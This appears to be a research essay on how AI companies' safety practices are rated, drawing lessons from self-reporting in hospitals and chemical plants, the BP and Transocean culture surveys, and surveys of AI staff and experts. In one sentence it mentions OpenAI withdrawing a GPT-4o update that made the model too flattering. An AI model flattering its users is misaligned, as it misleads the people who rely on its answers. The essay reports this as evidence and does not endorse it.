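The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index allows a cleaner comparison with SaferAI's ratings, because both cover the same subject under the same four headings. In December 2025, the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, while SaferAI, which assessed the frameworks available in October, rated Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Differences in scope explain little of this disagreement.

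The comments suggest that the graders valued different features of the text. SaferAI rewarded Meta for explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In 2026 the index's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security levels to a scheme from the American research organisation RAND. They liked Meta's analysis of threats but thought its framework covered chemical and biological risks inadequately. Both companies had published new frameworks by then, and the gap had narrowed to a C and a C-.

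### Should ratings agree at all?

Stelling and colleagues argue that their ratings and the others "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety. This is often a good explanation for why ratings differ. Meta, for example, may have written a fairly specific framework while doing little of the testing that AI Lab Watch looks for.

The reply fails if two hygiene inspectors disagree about the same kitchen, so it explains the difference between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch better than the difference between SaferAI and the index's reviewers, who were grading the same kind of document for the same purpose. Differences in weight can also be legitimate, since they may reflect different values. But readers can only use a difference in scope or weight if the rating's name and headline make clear what it covers. A ranking of AI companies "on safety" encourages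 people to compare it with every other such ranking.

Some disagreement will last because no outcome can show which rating is right. Berg (2025), a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, contrasts ESG ratings with credit ratings, which forecast one measurable event, the failure to repay a debt. ESG ratings have no such event to be checked against. Ratings of AI companies are in a similar position, at least while the accidents they are meant to help prevent remain rare.

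Forcing every rater to use the same method would hide the disagreement without resolving it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. Berg (2025) supports standardising what companies disclose but warns that regulating how raters interpret it could hold back innovation. For AI, this would mean requiring companies to report the same facts about their tests and safeguards, while letting SaferAI and the index's reviewers interpret those facts differently.

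Berg, Jay and colleagues also find useful information in ESG ratings despite the noise, especially about stock returns. The average of several noisy ratings is more accurate than a typical single rating if their errors are independent. Averaging SaferAI's rating with the AI Safety Index would help less, because errors in the evidence they share would remain.

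## Can organisations' own answers be trusted?

Much of the evidence that different ratings of AI companies have in common comes from the companies themselves, and a company that answers a rater's questions has an interest in scoring well.

Suppose a rater asks a hospital whether its staff follow a hand-washing protocol. The answer could mislead in several ways:

- The hospital says yes although it has no protocol.
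- It says yes because it has a protocol, though few nurses follow it.
- It sends figures for its best ward and leaves out the others.
- It doesn't answer.
- It improves hand washing because the rater asks about it, and neglects the cleaning of instruments because the rater doesn't.

Only the invented protocol is a lie. In the other cases, everything the hospital writes can be accurate.

### The AI Safety Index questionnaire

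The Future of Life Institute emailed its questionnaire to nine AI companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Sixteen of the 35 questions were about whistleblowing. The rest covered outside testing before release, internal use of new models, and safety teams, frameworks and emergency plans. Most questions were multiple choice, with room for comments.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they hold the top five places in the index. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and they hold the bottom four. xAI had answered for the previous edition, when it came fourth.

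Companies with good practices probably have more reason to answer. But answering also raises a company's score, because responding is one of the indicators and the answers give reviewers something to credit. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so it may have placed fifth because it filled in the form.

The answers the institute published depend heavily on how each company read the questions. For example, the institute asked whether each company had commissioned "independent" organisations, defined as having no financial or governance ties to the company, to test its model for dangerous abilities before release. Four of the five companies said yes, and Z.ai said no.

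A follow-up question covered each tester's ties. Google DeepMind replied that it checks its testers' independence and pays them for their time, but not for reaching particular conclusions. Such payment is normal, but it is a financial tie. OpenAI had named an American and a British government institute and several private organisations. It listed only the two institutes and METR as having no financial ties, and METR had decided not to test that model directly. OpenAI's "yes" still holds on a strict reading, because both institutes tested the model. Google DeepMind's "yes" holds only if at least one of its testers worked unpaid.

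Another question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having changed the model after the tests and described all the changes in its documentation. But it commented that it had made very minor changes, which the summary model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention. It justified its choice by pointing to a fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship model. On a plain reading, it should have ticked the option for changes it had not described.

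Google DeepMind deserves some credit, since readers know about the mismatch only because it explained its answer. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version and gave no further explanation, so readers can't tell whether they would have counted very minor changes. The published answer for OpenAI repeats Google DeepMind's text, including the references to Gemini. This is presumably a copying error, and it means readers can't see whatever OpenAI wrote.

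The institute also asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice:

| Company | Its own answer |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published yet |

The form asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to say what was missing and when they would finish it. Neither Anthropic nor Meta did. OpenAI may be further behind than Google DeepMind, or it may just define "implemented" more strictly. The grading sheet for reviewers wrongly listed Google DeepMind's framework as still in progress.

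Companies also chose what to leave out. The institute asked how many full-time technical staff worked in each safety team. Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. On emergency plans, Z.ai ticked all five measures, including a live drill in the past year and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but attached no evidence. The institute's report then listed "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths. OpenAI ticked none of the five and described its plans in its own words. It mentioned withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and outsiders can check this because the withdrawal was public.

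Candid answers can hurt a company. OpenAI admitted that outside testers finished their work only after it had made its model widely available to its own staff. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. xAI, which didn't answer, received no such advice.

### Questionnaires that everyone can read

The G7 group of wealthy democracies has its own voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Launched in February 2025, it covers seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling. The OECD publishes every submission in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken part. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The Future of Life Institute notes that the three Chinese companies in its index are based outside the G7.

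The institute gives reviewers the answers to its own survey as evidence, but for the Hiroshima framework it records whether a company submitted a report, on the grounds that taking part shows a willingness to be held accountable. A company therefore gets credit on that indicator whether or not its answers are true. The answers are public, so a rival, journalist or employee who checked them could expose a false one.

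Self-reports suit the Foundation Model Transparency Index better, because it measures how much companies disclose. If a company reports the computing power it used, that disclosure is itself what Wan and colleagues want to measure. But a false figure would earn the same point as a true one unless the team noticed.

Nobody has compared the answers given to these schemes with an independent record, so their accuracy is unknown. Researchers have made such comparisons for hospitals and factories.

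### Hospitals that gave themselves full marks

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, asks hospitals which recommended practices they have adopted. In 2006 this part of its survey, the Safe Practices Survey, had 27 items, such as nurse staffing and hand washing. Leapfrog sorted the hospitals into four equal groups by score and published the results online.

In a JAMA article summarised by Medical Xpress (2009), Leslie Kernisan and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, compared these scores with the share of patients who died in hospital. They studied the 155 of 1,075 participating hospitals that appeared in a national sample of patient records. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, how many the hospital treated and whether it was a teaching hospital, they found death rates of 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00% from the lowest-scoring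 group to the highest. Patients in the highest-scoring hospitals were about as likely to die there as patients in the lowest-scoring ones.

Death rates are an insensitive measure, though, because most patients who die in hospital would have died whatever the hospital's hand-washing policy. Better practices could prevent many infections and hardly change the death rate. In a comment on HealthBlawg (2009), Adams Dudley, one of the study's authors, also warned against dismissing the whole survey, because the study covered only one of its four parts and other researchers had found lower death rates at hospitals that did well on the other three.

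Those researchers had looked at 1,860 hospitals. One of their questions was whether a hospital's doctors ordered drugs and tests by computer. Hospitals where they did scored 95.2% on the quality of heart attack care, against 92.0% for those where they did not and 90.1% for those that chose not to report. This may be because richer hospitals are more likely to have both the computers and better care. Even so, both the answers and the refusals to answer were informative.

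Shawna Smith, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues at the University of Michigan later tested the Safe Practices scores against infections, which these practices should affect more directly. They used 2013 data on 1,089 hospitals that reported their scores. By then there were eight practices, and on each of seven, more than half of the hospitals gave themselves full marks. No score was associated with the rate of either of two common infections caused by catheters and similar lines. One score was associated with a slightly lower chance of a government penalty for harm to patients. With eight scores tested against four outcomes, the researchers could have expected one or two such links by chance.

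The hospitals may have answered truthfully. Meddings told Gavin in *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades* that the hand-hygiene item covers whether a hospital has certain protocols, not how often its staff wash their hands. A hospital could therefore honestly report full marks even if its staff rarely washed their hands.

Smith and colleagues also found that Leapfrog's grading formula discouraged honesty. It compared each hospital's score with the average of those that reported, so when most hospitals reported full marks, a hospital gained little by doing the same but lost a lot by admitting a weakness. For example, if nine hospitals report 100 and a tenth admits to 80, the average is 98, which puts the nine 2 points above it and the tenth 18 below.

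The researchers then simulated scores for 1,080 hospitals that had not reported theirs. If those hospitals had reported scores as low as the bottom 1% of participants, 98% would have dropped by at least one letter grade. With scores at the bottom 10%, 54% would have. An average hospital had a reason to take part, since a median score would have raised the grade in 49% of cases, but a hospital with real problems did better by not reporting. Gavin reports that Leapfrog was about to change its formula, so these figures describe the old one. The University of Michigan's own hospital system takes part in the survey.

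According to its *How Safe is Your Hospital?*, Leapfrog now combines up to 32 measures into a single letter grade twice a year. One of them is a government measure of complications among Medicare patients.

### Companies that confessed to breaking the law

A company's report that it broke the law ought to be more believable than the favourable answers hospitals gave about themselves in Leapfrog's survey, because it reflects badly on the company.

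American companies once had good reason not to look for their own environmental violations. Some that searched their plants and corrected the violations they found then had to pay large fines for them, as the brewer Coors did in Colorado. Several states responded by letting companies keep such internal reviews secret, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead offered lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.

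A company that accepts the offer also agrees to keep monitoring itself. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested whether companies do so. The paper borrows the idea of a costly signal from economics. A signal doesn't distinguish good companies from bad ones if both can easily send it. Signing a code of conduct costs little, so it is weak evidence about a company. Admitting a violation to a regulator costs more, and a company that has neglected its plant may have more to lose by it.

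Toffel and Short found that plants which committed to monitoring themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But they found evidence of both effects only at plants that already had clean records, not at those with a history of violations. A company's self-report was therefore a good sign mainly when its record already gave regulators a reason to trust it.

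In the published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) report more broadly that firms which disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The pollution result is stronger evidence, because regulators who visit a plant less often will find fewer violations even if nothing has improved, whereas toxic releases don't depend on an inspector's visit.

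The plants also chose whether to disclose, and managers who did may already have been planning to clean up. In that case, disclosure was a sign of their plans and did not cause the improvement, but a rater who only wants to know which plants are safer can still use it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Each year, member companies assessed their own progress and sent the association results that their chief executives had signed but no outsider had to check.

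The codes required companies to take certain actions without specifying the results they had to achieve. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the pollution prevention code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't set an amount. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

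King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic chemical releases that factories must report to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

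Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. Membership offered them some protection, since after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice.

Members did not improve faster than other companies, and may have improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate at which companies outside the programme cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. This gap remained when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. Members also improved more slowly on the measure that adjusts for a factory's size and type, but that gap was no longer statistically significant in the same within-firm comparison. King and Lenox therefore conclude only that they found no sign of a benefit.

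The study has other limits. King and Lenox did not see the companies' self-assessments, so they could not check them line by line. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. And toxic releases are only one subject covered by the six codes. A defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

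### What makes an answer more believable

Precise questions leave organisations less room for a generous reading. Hospitals' answers about computerised ordering were associated with better care, but their answers about broad safety practices had little association with it. King and Lenox's study contains a similar contrast between two kinds of self-report. The trade association let companies describe their own progress, whereas the EPA asked how much of each chemical they released, and its figures varied enough to separate clean companies from dirty ones. A precise question can still get a false answer, but someone can prove it false. For AI companies, "implemented" is a vague answer, but outside testers can confirm the number of days they had access to a model.

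A rater can also ask for evidence with each answer. None of these studies compares answers with and without evidence, so the case for this rests mostly on reasoning. Responsible Care suggests that a signature is a poor substitute, since chief executives signed every assessment and members improved no faster than non-members. The evidence also has to support the particular claim. Google DeepMind answered that its framework was fully implemented and linked to the framework itself, which shows what the company has promised, and to a model card describing its tests, which supports only part of the claim.

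Penalties for false answers matter most when organisations gain from giving false answers. Responsible Care had no such penalties in practice, and it attracted dirtier companies. Leapfrog's old formula was worse, because it punished hospitals for admitting weaknesses but not for hiding them. The EPA reduced fines for companies that confessed and could still fine those that didn't. Of the three programmes, only the EPA's was associated with better results among participants, but it did not work for plants with bad records, so the incentives alone were not enough. An organisation that gives the Future of Life Institute a false answer risks only embarrassment if it is found out.

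Penalties deter false answers only if somebody checks the answers. Suppose a company gains $100,000 from a false answer, and a rater who catches it takes away the gain and imposes a fine. If the rater checks one answer in 20 at random, the fine has to exceed $1.9 million for lying to lose money on average (0.95 × $100,000 ÷ 0.05). If the rater checks one in five, the fine has to exceed $400,000. A rater that can't impose fines has to rely on damage to the company's reputation, so it needs to check more often.

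None of the studies isolates the effect of random checks. Toffel and Short reviewed earlier research on self-regulation. Most studies had found little or no effect, but some programmes with outside monitoring and certification had improved companies' performance. King and Lenox give the example of the American nuclear industry, whose association also wrote its own standards but twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator. The regulator could inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

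Raters of AI companies don't have a regulator's backing, but they could still check a few answers. The Future of Life Institute could run a small audit by picking some answers at random after the companies reply and asking for the test contract or the record of the emergency drill. If a company refused, the institute could publish the refusal beside the answer.

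## What can surveys of employees and outside experts show?

A rater who doubts a company's own answers can survey its employees or outside experts. Employees often know about a leaking valve or a skipped check long before their managers do, but they may not mention it in a survey if they think their boss will read the answers.

### How a safety climate questionnaire works

The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early and influential safety climate questionnaire in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980). Its 40 items covered eight topics, including managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the pace of work, and whether working safely helped a person's chances of promotion. Zohar gave it to 20 production workers in each of 20 Israeli factories. Workers in the same factory largely agreed, and factories with better climates tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged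 more effective.

Most later questionnaires also ask people how far they agree with a list of statements, often on a five-point scale. In 2006 the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, put 65 statements to refinery workers. One was "This refinery provides adequate training on hazard identification, control and reporting." Another was that workers don't bother to report minor incidents, so agreeing with it counted against the refinery. Mixing positive and negative statements makes it easier to spot people who tick "agree" for every one.

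Statements about the same topic should get similar answers from the same person. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, it depends on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the statements in a questionnaire have an average correlation of 0.3 with each other, five statements give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68 and ten give 0.81. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7. But a questionnaire can reach a high alpha by asking almost the same question ten times, so a high alpha doesn't prove that the questionnaire covers the subject.

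Because climate is a shared perception, workers in the same place also have to agree with one another. On a five-point scale, a common index of agreement is:

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ 2

Here s² is the variance of the workers' answers, and 2 is the variance expected if they all answered at random. If five workers answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 4 and the index is 0.75, which is above the usual minimum of 0.7. If they answer 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the average is still 4, but the index falls below zero, so there is no shared climate to report, perhaps because the worker who answered 1 is the only one on the night shift.

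An average of 3.8 out of 5 means little on its own, so survey firms compare it with results from similar workplaces. That requires many organisations to have used the same questions. The Baker Panel found no suitable questionnaire on process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks as opposed to everyday injuries. The panel therefore wrote its own questionnaire, which had no benchmark, and then made it public. Two years after the panel reported, Rodriguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list for *Impact of BP Baker Report*. The respondents knew the report and thought its findings applied to other plants, but the survey also found that few organisations had used the questionnaire, so a refinery that adopted it would still have had little to compare its results with.

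### Climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies. A work group's shared view of its safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents and injuries, the strongest of any factor examined. An individual worker's view of the climate had a weaker correlation.

A correlation between safety climate and injuries doesn't show which came first. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that used climate to predict injuries from studies that used earlier injuries to predict climate. For an organisation's overall climate, the correlation was −0.24 when climate came first and −0.29 when injuries did, so past injuries predicted climate at least as well as climate predicted later injuries. People tend to think less of management after a colleague is injured, so a rater who treats their answers as a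 forecast is partly measuring past accidents.

A correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries, so climate scores are a weak guide to which of two workplaces will have more injuries. Beus and colleagues also found that the link was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Workers' views of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most consistently.

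These studies mostly count ordinary injuries, such as cuts and falls, because those happen often enough to analyse. Explosions are too rare for that, so most of the evidence on them comes from individual cases. In two of the best-known cases, the company had surveyed its workers shortly before the disaster.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower, and the escaping fuel exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

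The refinery's manager had ordered a safety culture survey a few months earlier to find out the "brutal facts", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005. They wrote that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget "before anything else". Workers blamed accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing. They ranked making money as management's top priority and people as its lowest. Injured workers often felt that BP blamed them instead of looking for deeper causes, as ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* also reported.

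The consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among those "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about major accidents.

The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. In February they presented them to two BP vice-presidents, along with the three deaths at the site in 2004. But BP's refining executives had already ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager had got less than half of it restored. At the February meeting, the refinery's leaders asked BP to restore another $41 million, but only in the 2006 budget.

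Executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the personal injury rate had improved. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls, and gives little indication of whether pipes and tanks will hold their contents. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and spills from equipment at the refinery rose from 399 to 607 a year. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the manager summarised the survey for supervisors. The manager also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and praised work that had led a senior executive to raise the site's bonus scores.

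Frequent changes of management made things worse. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, and the consultants concluded that managers found it easier to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

The workers were right to fear a catastrophe, but the survey could not show managers where it would happen. All 15 people who died were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit's vent. BP could have moved the trailers quickly, but they don't appear among the survey's main findings, as listed by the Chemical Safety Board. The workers' fears were general, so managers needed an engineering inspection to identify what to fix.

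### The same questions at five refineries

After the explosion, the Baker Panel surveyed all five of BP's American refineries in May 2006. It recruited staff through a video that featured the president of the main union, offered the form on paper and online, and promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) answered. Texas City had the highest response rate, 76%.

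In other workforce surveys, 60% favourable answers may count as a good result. The panel thought this was too lenient when the risk is an explosion, and generally took unfavourable answers near or above 20% as a sign that managers should pay more attention. It added that no single percentage proves that a culture is strong or weak.

At the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the answers depended heavily on a person's job:

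| Whiting refinery | Operations managers | Operators | Maintenance workers | Contractors | Full-time health, safety and environment staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the culture encourages people to raise concerns | 89% | 84% | 86% | 77% | 74% |
| Agreed that they don't hesitate to report hazards, even if a co-worker is involved | 99% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 97% |
| Disagreed that process safety had enough funding | 19% | 26% | 20% | 5% | 44% |
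| Disagreed that they could influence process safety policy | 3% | 26% | 38% | 18% | 18% |

Contractors were the least likely to report a hazard but the least worried about funding, perhaps because they knew little about the budget. The safety staff, who probably knew most about it, were by far the most worried. A single average for the refinery would have hidden their concern, since there are few of them.

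The panel also interviewed more than 700 people, and its overall judgement was harsher than one would expect from the Whiting figures. Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal that the panel had concluded that employees at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not feel comfortable talking to management about safety.

At Texas City, the timing of the interviews may have affected the answers. BP shut down the whole refinery in September 2005 before a hurricane. It began the restart in March 2006, bringing back each piece of equipment only once engineers had approved it. In January and February, hourly workers told the panel's staff that profit came before safety, and some feared retribution for raising concerns. Managers interviewed in May said the restart had changed workers' minds. The culture may have improved in those months, or managers may have had a more favourable view of it than workers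 did. The panel had no earlier survey of its own to compare with, so it called its results a "snapshot".

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that BP leased from the drilling company Transocean, had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from the well. It killed 11 people and caused the worst oil spill in American history. According to the law firm Parker Waichman, two inspectors from the safety consultancy Lloyd's Register had visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that Transocean had wanted to understand its safety culture "proactively".

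The New York Times obtained the confidential results that July. In its article, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010), workers said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig". Only about half felt they could report, without reprisal, actions that might lead to a risky situation, according to the extracts in *From a Transocean Survey* (2010). The inspectors traced this fear to decisions made at the company's Houston offices, not to the leaders on the rig. One worker was "petrified" of dropping anything from a height, even over a closed-off area, because they could lose their job for it. Nearly everyone thought Transocean's system for tracking safety issues was counterproductive, and many workers entered false data in it.

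Other answers were reassuring. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the inspectors as writing that "almost everyone" felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the rig could deal with the matter itself. Workers trusted others on the rig but distrusted the head office, and a single question about whether they felt free to speak up would have combined these two attitudes.

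Transocean had five weeks between the inspectors' visit and the blowout, very little time to change how a head office treats its staff. Its injury record was also reassuring, as BP's had been at Texas City. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* reports that a spokesperson pointed to seven years without a lost-time incident, an injury that keeps someone off work. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on that record.

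The survey's warning was also less specific than it looks in hindsight. Investigators later traced the blowout to a failed cement seal and a misread pressure test, which are not faults that a culture survey detects. A separate equipment assessment for Transocean was more specific. It found that the company had not fully inspected key parts of the blowout preventer (the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency) since 2000, although guidelines required an inspection every three to five years.

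Both surveys are famous because a disaster followed. Workers at other rigs and refineries must have given equally bleak answers without a disaster following, so these two cases can't show how often such answers correctly warn of one. They do show that managers can discount a warning from their staff because a simpler measure, the injury rate, looks good.

### What employees write online

BP and Transocean paid for their surveys and kept the results confidential. Outsiders can instead read the anonymous reviews that employees post on websites such as Glassdoor. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang (2022) used statistical methods to extract signs of misconduct risk from the text of these reviews. Adding these measures to data on a firm's size, performance, industry, past violations and press coverage improved predictions of later corporate misconduct. The measures were also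 associated with later complaints by employee whistleblowers.

Reviewers on these sites choose whether to write, and a company can encourage satisfied staff to post. The method also needs a lot of text for each company, so it suits a bank with 50,000 employees better than an AI developer with a few hundred. Misconduct such as fraud or underpayment is much more common than the severe accidents that AI companies' safety frameworks try to prevent.

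### Staff at AI companies

None of the AI ratings described so far surveys employees. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, suggest that regulators could require AI developers to do well in independent safety culture assessments, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear plants. The agency's teams survey and interview staff, watch operations and examine past decisions, so they can compare what people tell them with what they see.

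The closest thing to an independent staff survey in the AI industry comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who raise concerns. AIWI asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company handles reports. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report but had published no results by early December 2026.

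AIWI tells staff, "We do not compare or rank companies," so employees who own shares in their company have no reason to make it look better than it is, and those with a grudge gain nothing by making it look worse. But a scorecard has to compare companies. If the Future of Life Institute added staff answers to its AI Safety Index, each respondent would know that a harsh answer could lower their company's grade.

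AIWI also has to verify that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It recruits through channels it trusts, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says in its answers to common questions that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". These statements may refer to different data, but the apparent contradiction could still put off an employee who fears exposure.

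The fear has a basis. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, threatening them with the loss of equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). AIWI cites a claim that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms, and has since removed the policy. But The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

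Employees may also keep quiet for financial reasons when no contract requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning stock market listings when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). "It's what we've all been saying," a colleague wrote in a staff group chat. Employees at several companies had been discussing such worries in encrypted chats and at private dinners. An earlier report for the US State Department also relied on private conversations. Many of the AI company employees who shared concerns for the report thought they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public, one author told TIME (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

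These accounts show that some employees are worried, but not how many, which a survey should be able to estimate. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the communications agency Movchan, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. The result also depends on how the agency found its respondents, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than staff at the leading developers.

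Self-selection can make such a figure too high or too low. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them (20%) are seriously worried. If 30% of the worried employees answer a survey and 10% of the others do, 43% of the responses will come from worried people. If fear of exposure means that only 5% of the worried employees answer, the share falls to 11%. A high response rate limits this error. At the Baker Panel's 72% response rate, a result of 20% would mean that between 14% and 42% of the whole workforce held that view. A survey of current staff also misses people like Coxon who have already left.

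Results from small teams are also hard to report. The employees who know most about a model's dangers may belong to a testing team of 12, below the Baker Panel's minimum of 15 for reporting a group's results. Merging them with the sales department protects their anonymity but hides their answers, as an average for Whiting would have hidden those of its safety staff. Even a sensible minimum can fail if the organiser publishes results for overlapping groups, because anyone who knows the averages for a department of 40 and a team of 30 within it can work out the average of the other ten.

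Whistleblowing research suggests some ways to reduce employees' fear of speaking up. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examine cases from 15 industries and recommend anonymity, legal protection and financial rewards. Anonymity matters for surveys too. Rewards suit reports that investigators can check, but paying for bad news in an anonymous survey would encourage people to make it up.

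### Experts as respondents

Outside experts lack inside knowledge of any one company, but they may be able to identify the practices that a rating should look for. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Almost all (98%) agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them, and hire people to try to break their safeguards.

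This agreement is decent support for including those practices in a rating, especially since respondents from the companies agreed with the statements more, on average, than the others did. It does not help a rater set weights, because experts who endorse everything have not said what matters most. Respondents also did not have to choose between practices. Asking them which ten they would keep if a company could adopt only ten would probably have revealed more disagreement. The answers are opinions about which practices would help, and few of these practices had a track record by 2023.

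The choice of experts matters too. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. Their sample gives a better picture of the profession than 51 invited specialists. But most of the researchers have probably never studied a company's safety governance, so the smaller group may be better for grading a framework.

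Experts can also grade companies directly in a survey, as in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. A Delphi study then lets them revise their grades after seeing one another's reasons. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on this method in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. But those experiments mostly used questions with a correct answer, such as forecasts that researchers could later check. A grade for a safety framework has no such answer, so a reader can't tell whether the revised grades are more accurate or just more alike.

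Extra rounds of grading help most when one grader has noticed something the others missed, such as a clause that lets a company's chief executive waive a safety test. They can mislead when graders give in to the majority or drop out. Suppose seven of ten graders give a company 4 points out of 5 and the other three give it 1, for an average of 3.1. If two of the three critics don't return for the second round, the average rises to 3.6 and the spread shrinks, although nobody has changed their grade. Organisers should publish the first-round grades and the number of graders who dropped out along with the final result.

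### Customers and neighbours

People who live near a refinery bear much of its risk and can report smells and alarms, but they see little of its management and can't judge whether a pressure valve works. The Baker Panel held an evening meeting near each of the five refineries, advertised it in local newspapers and let anyone speak. The meetings gave the panel leads to follow up, but the speakers were not a random sample of residents, and the panel's questionnaire went only to the workforce.

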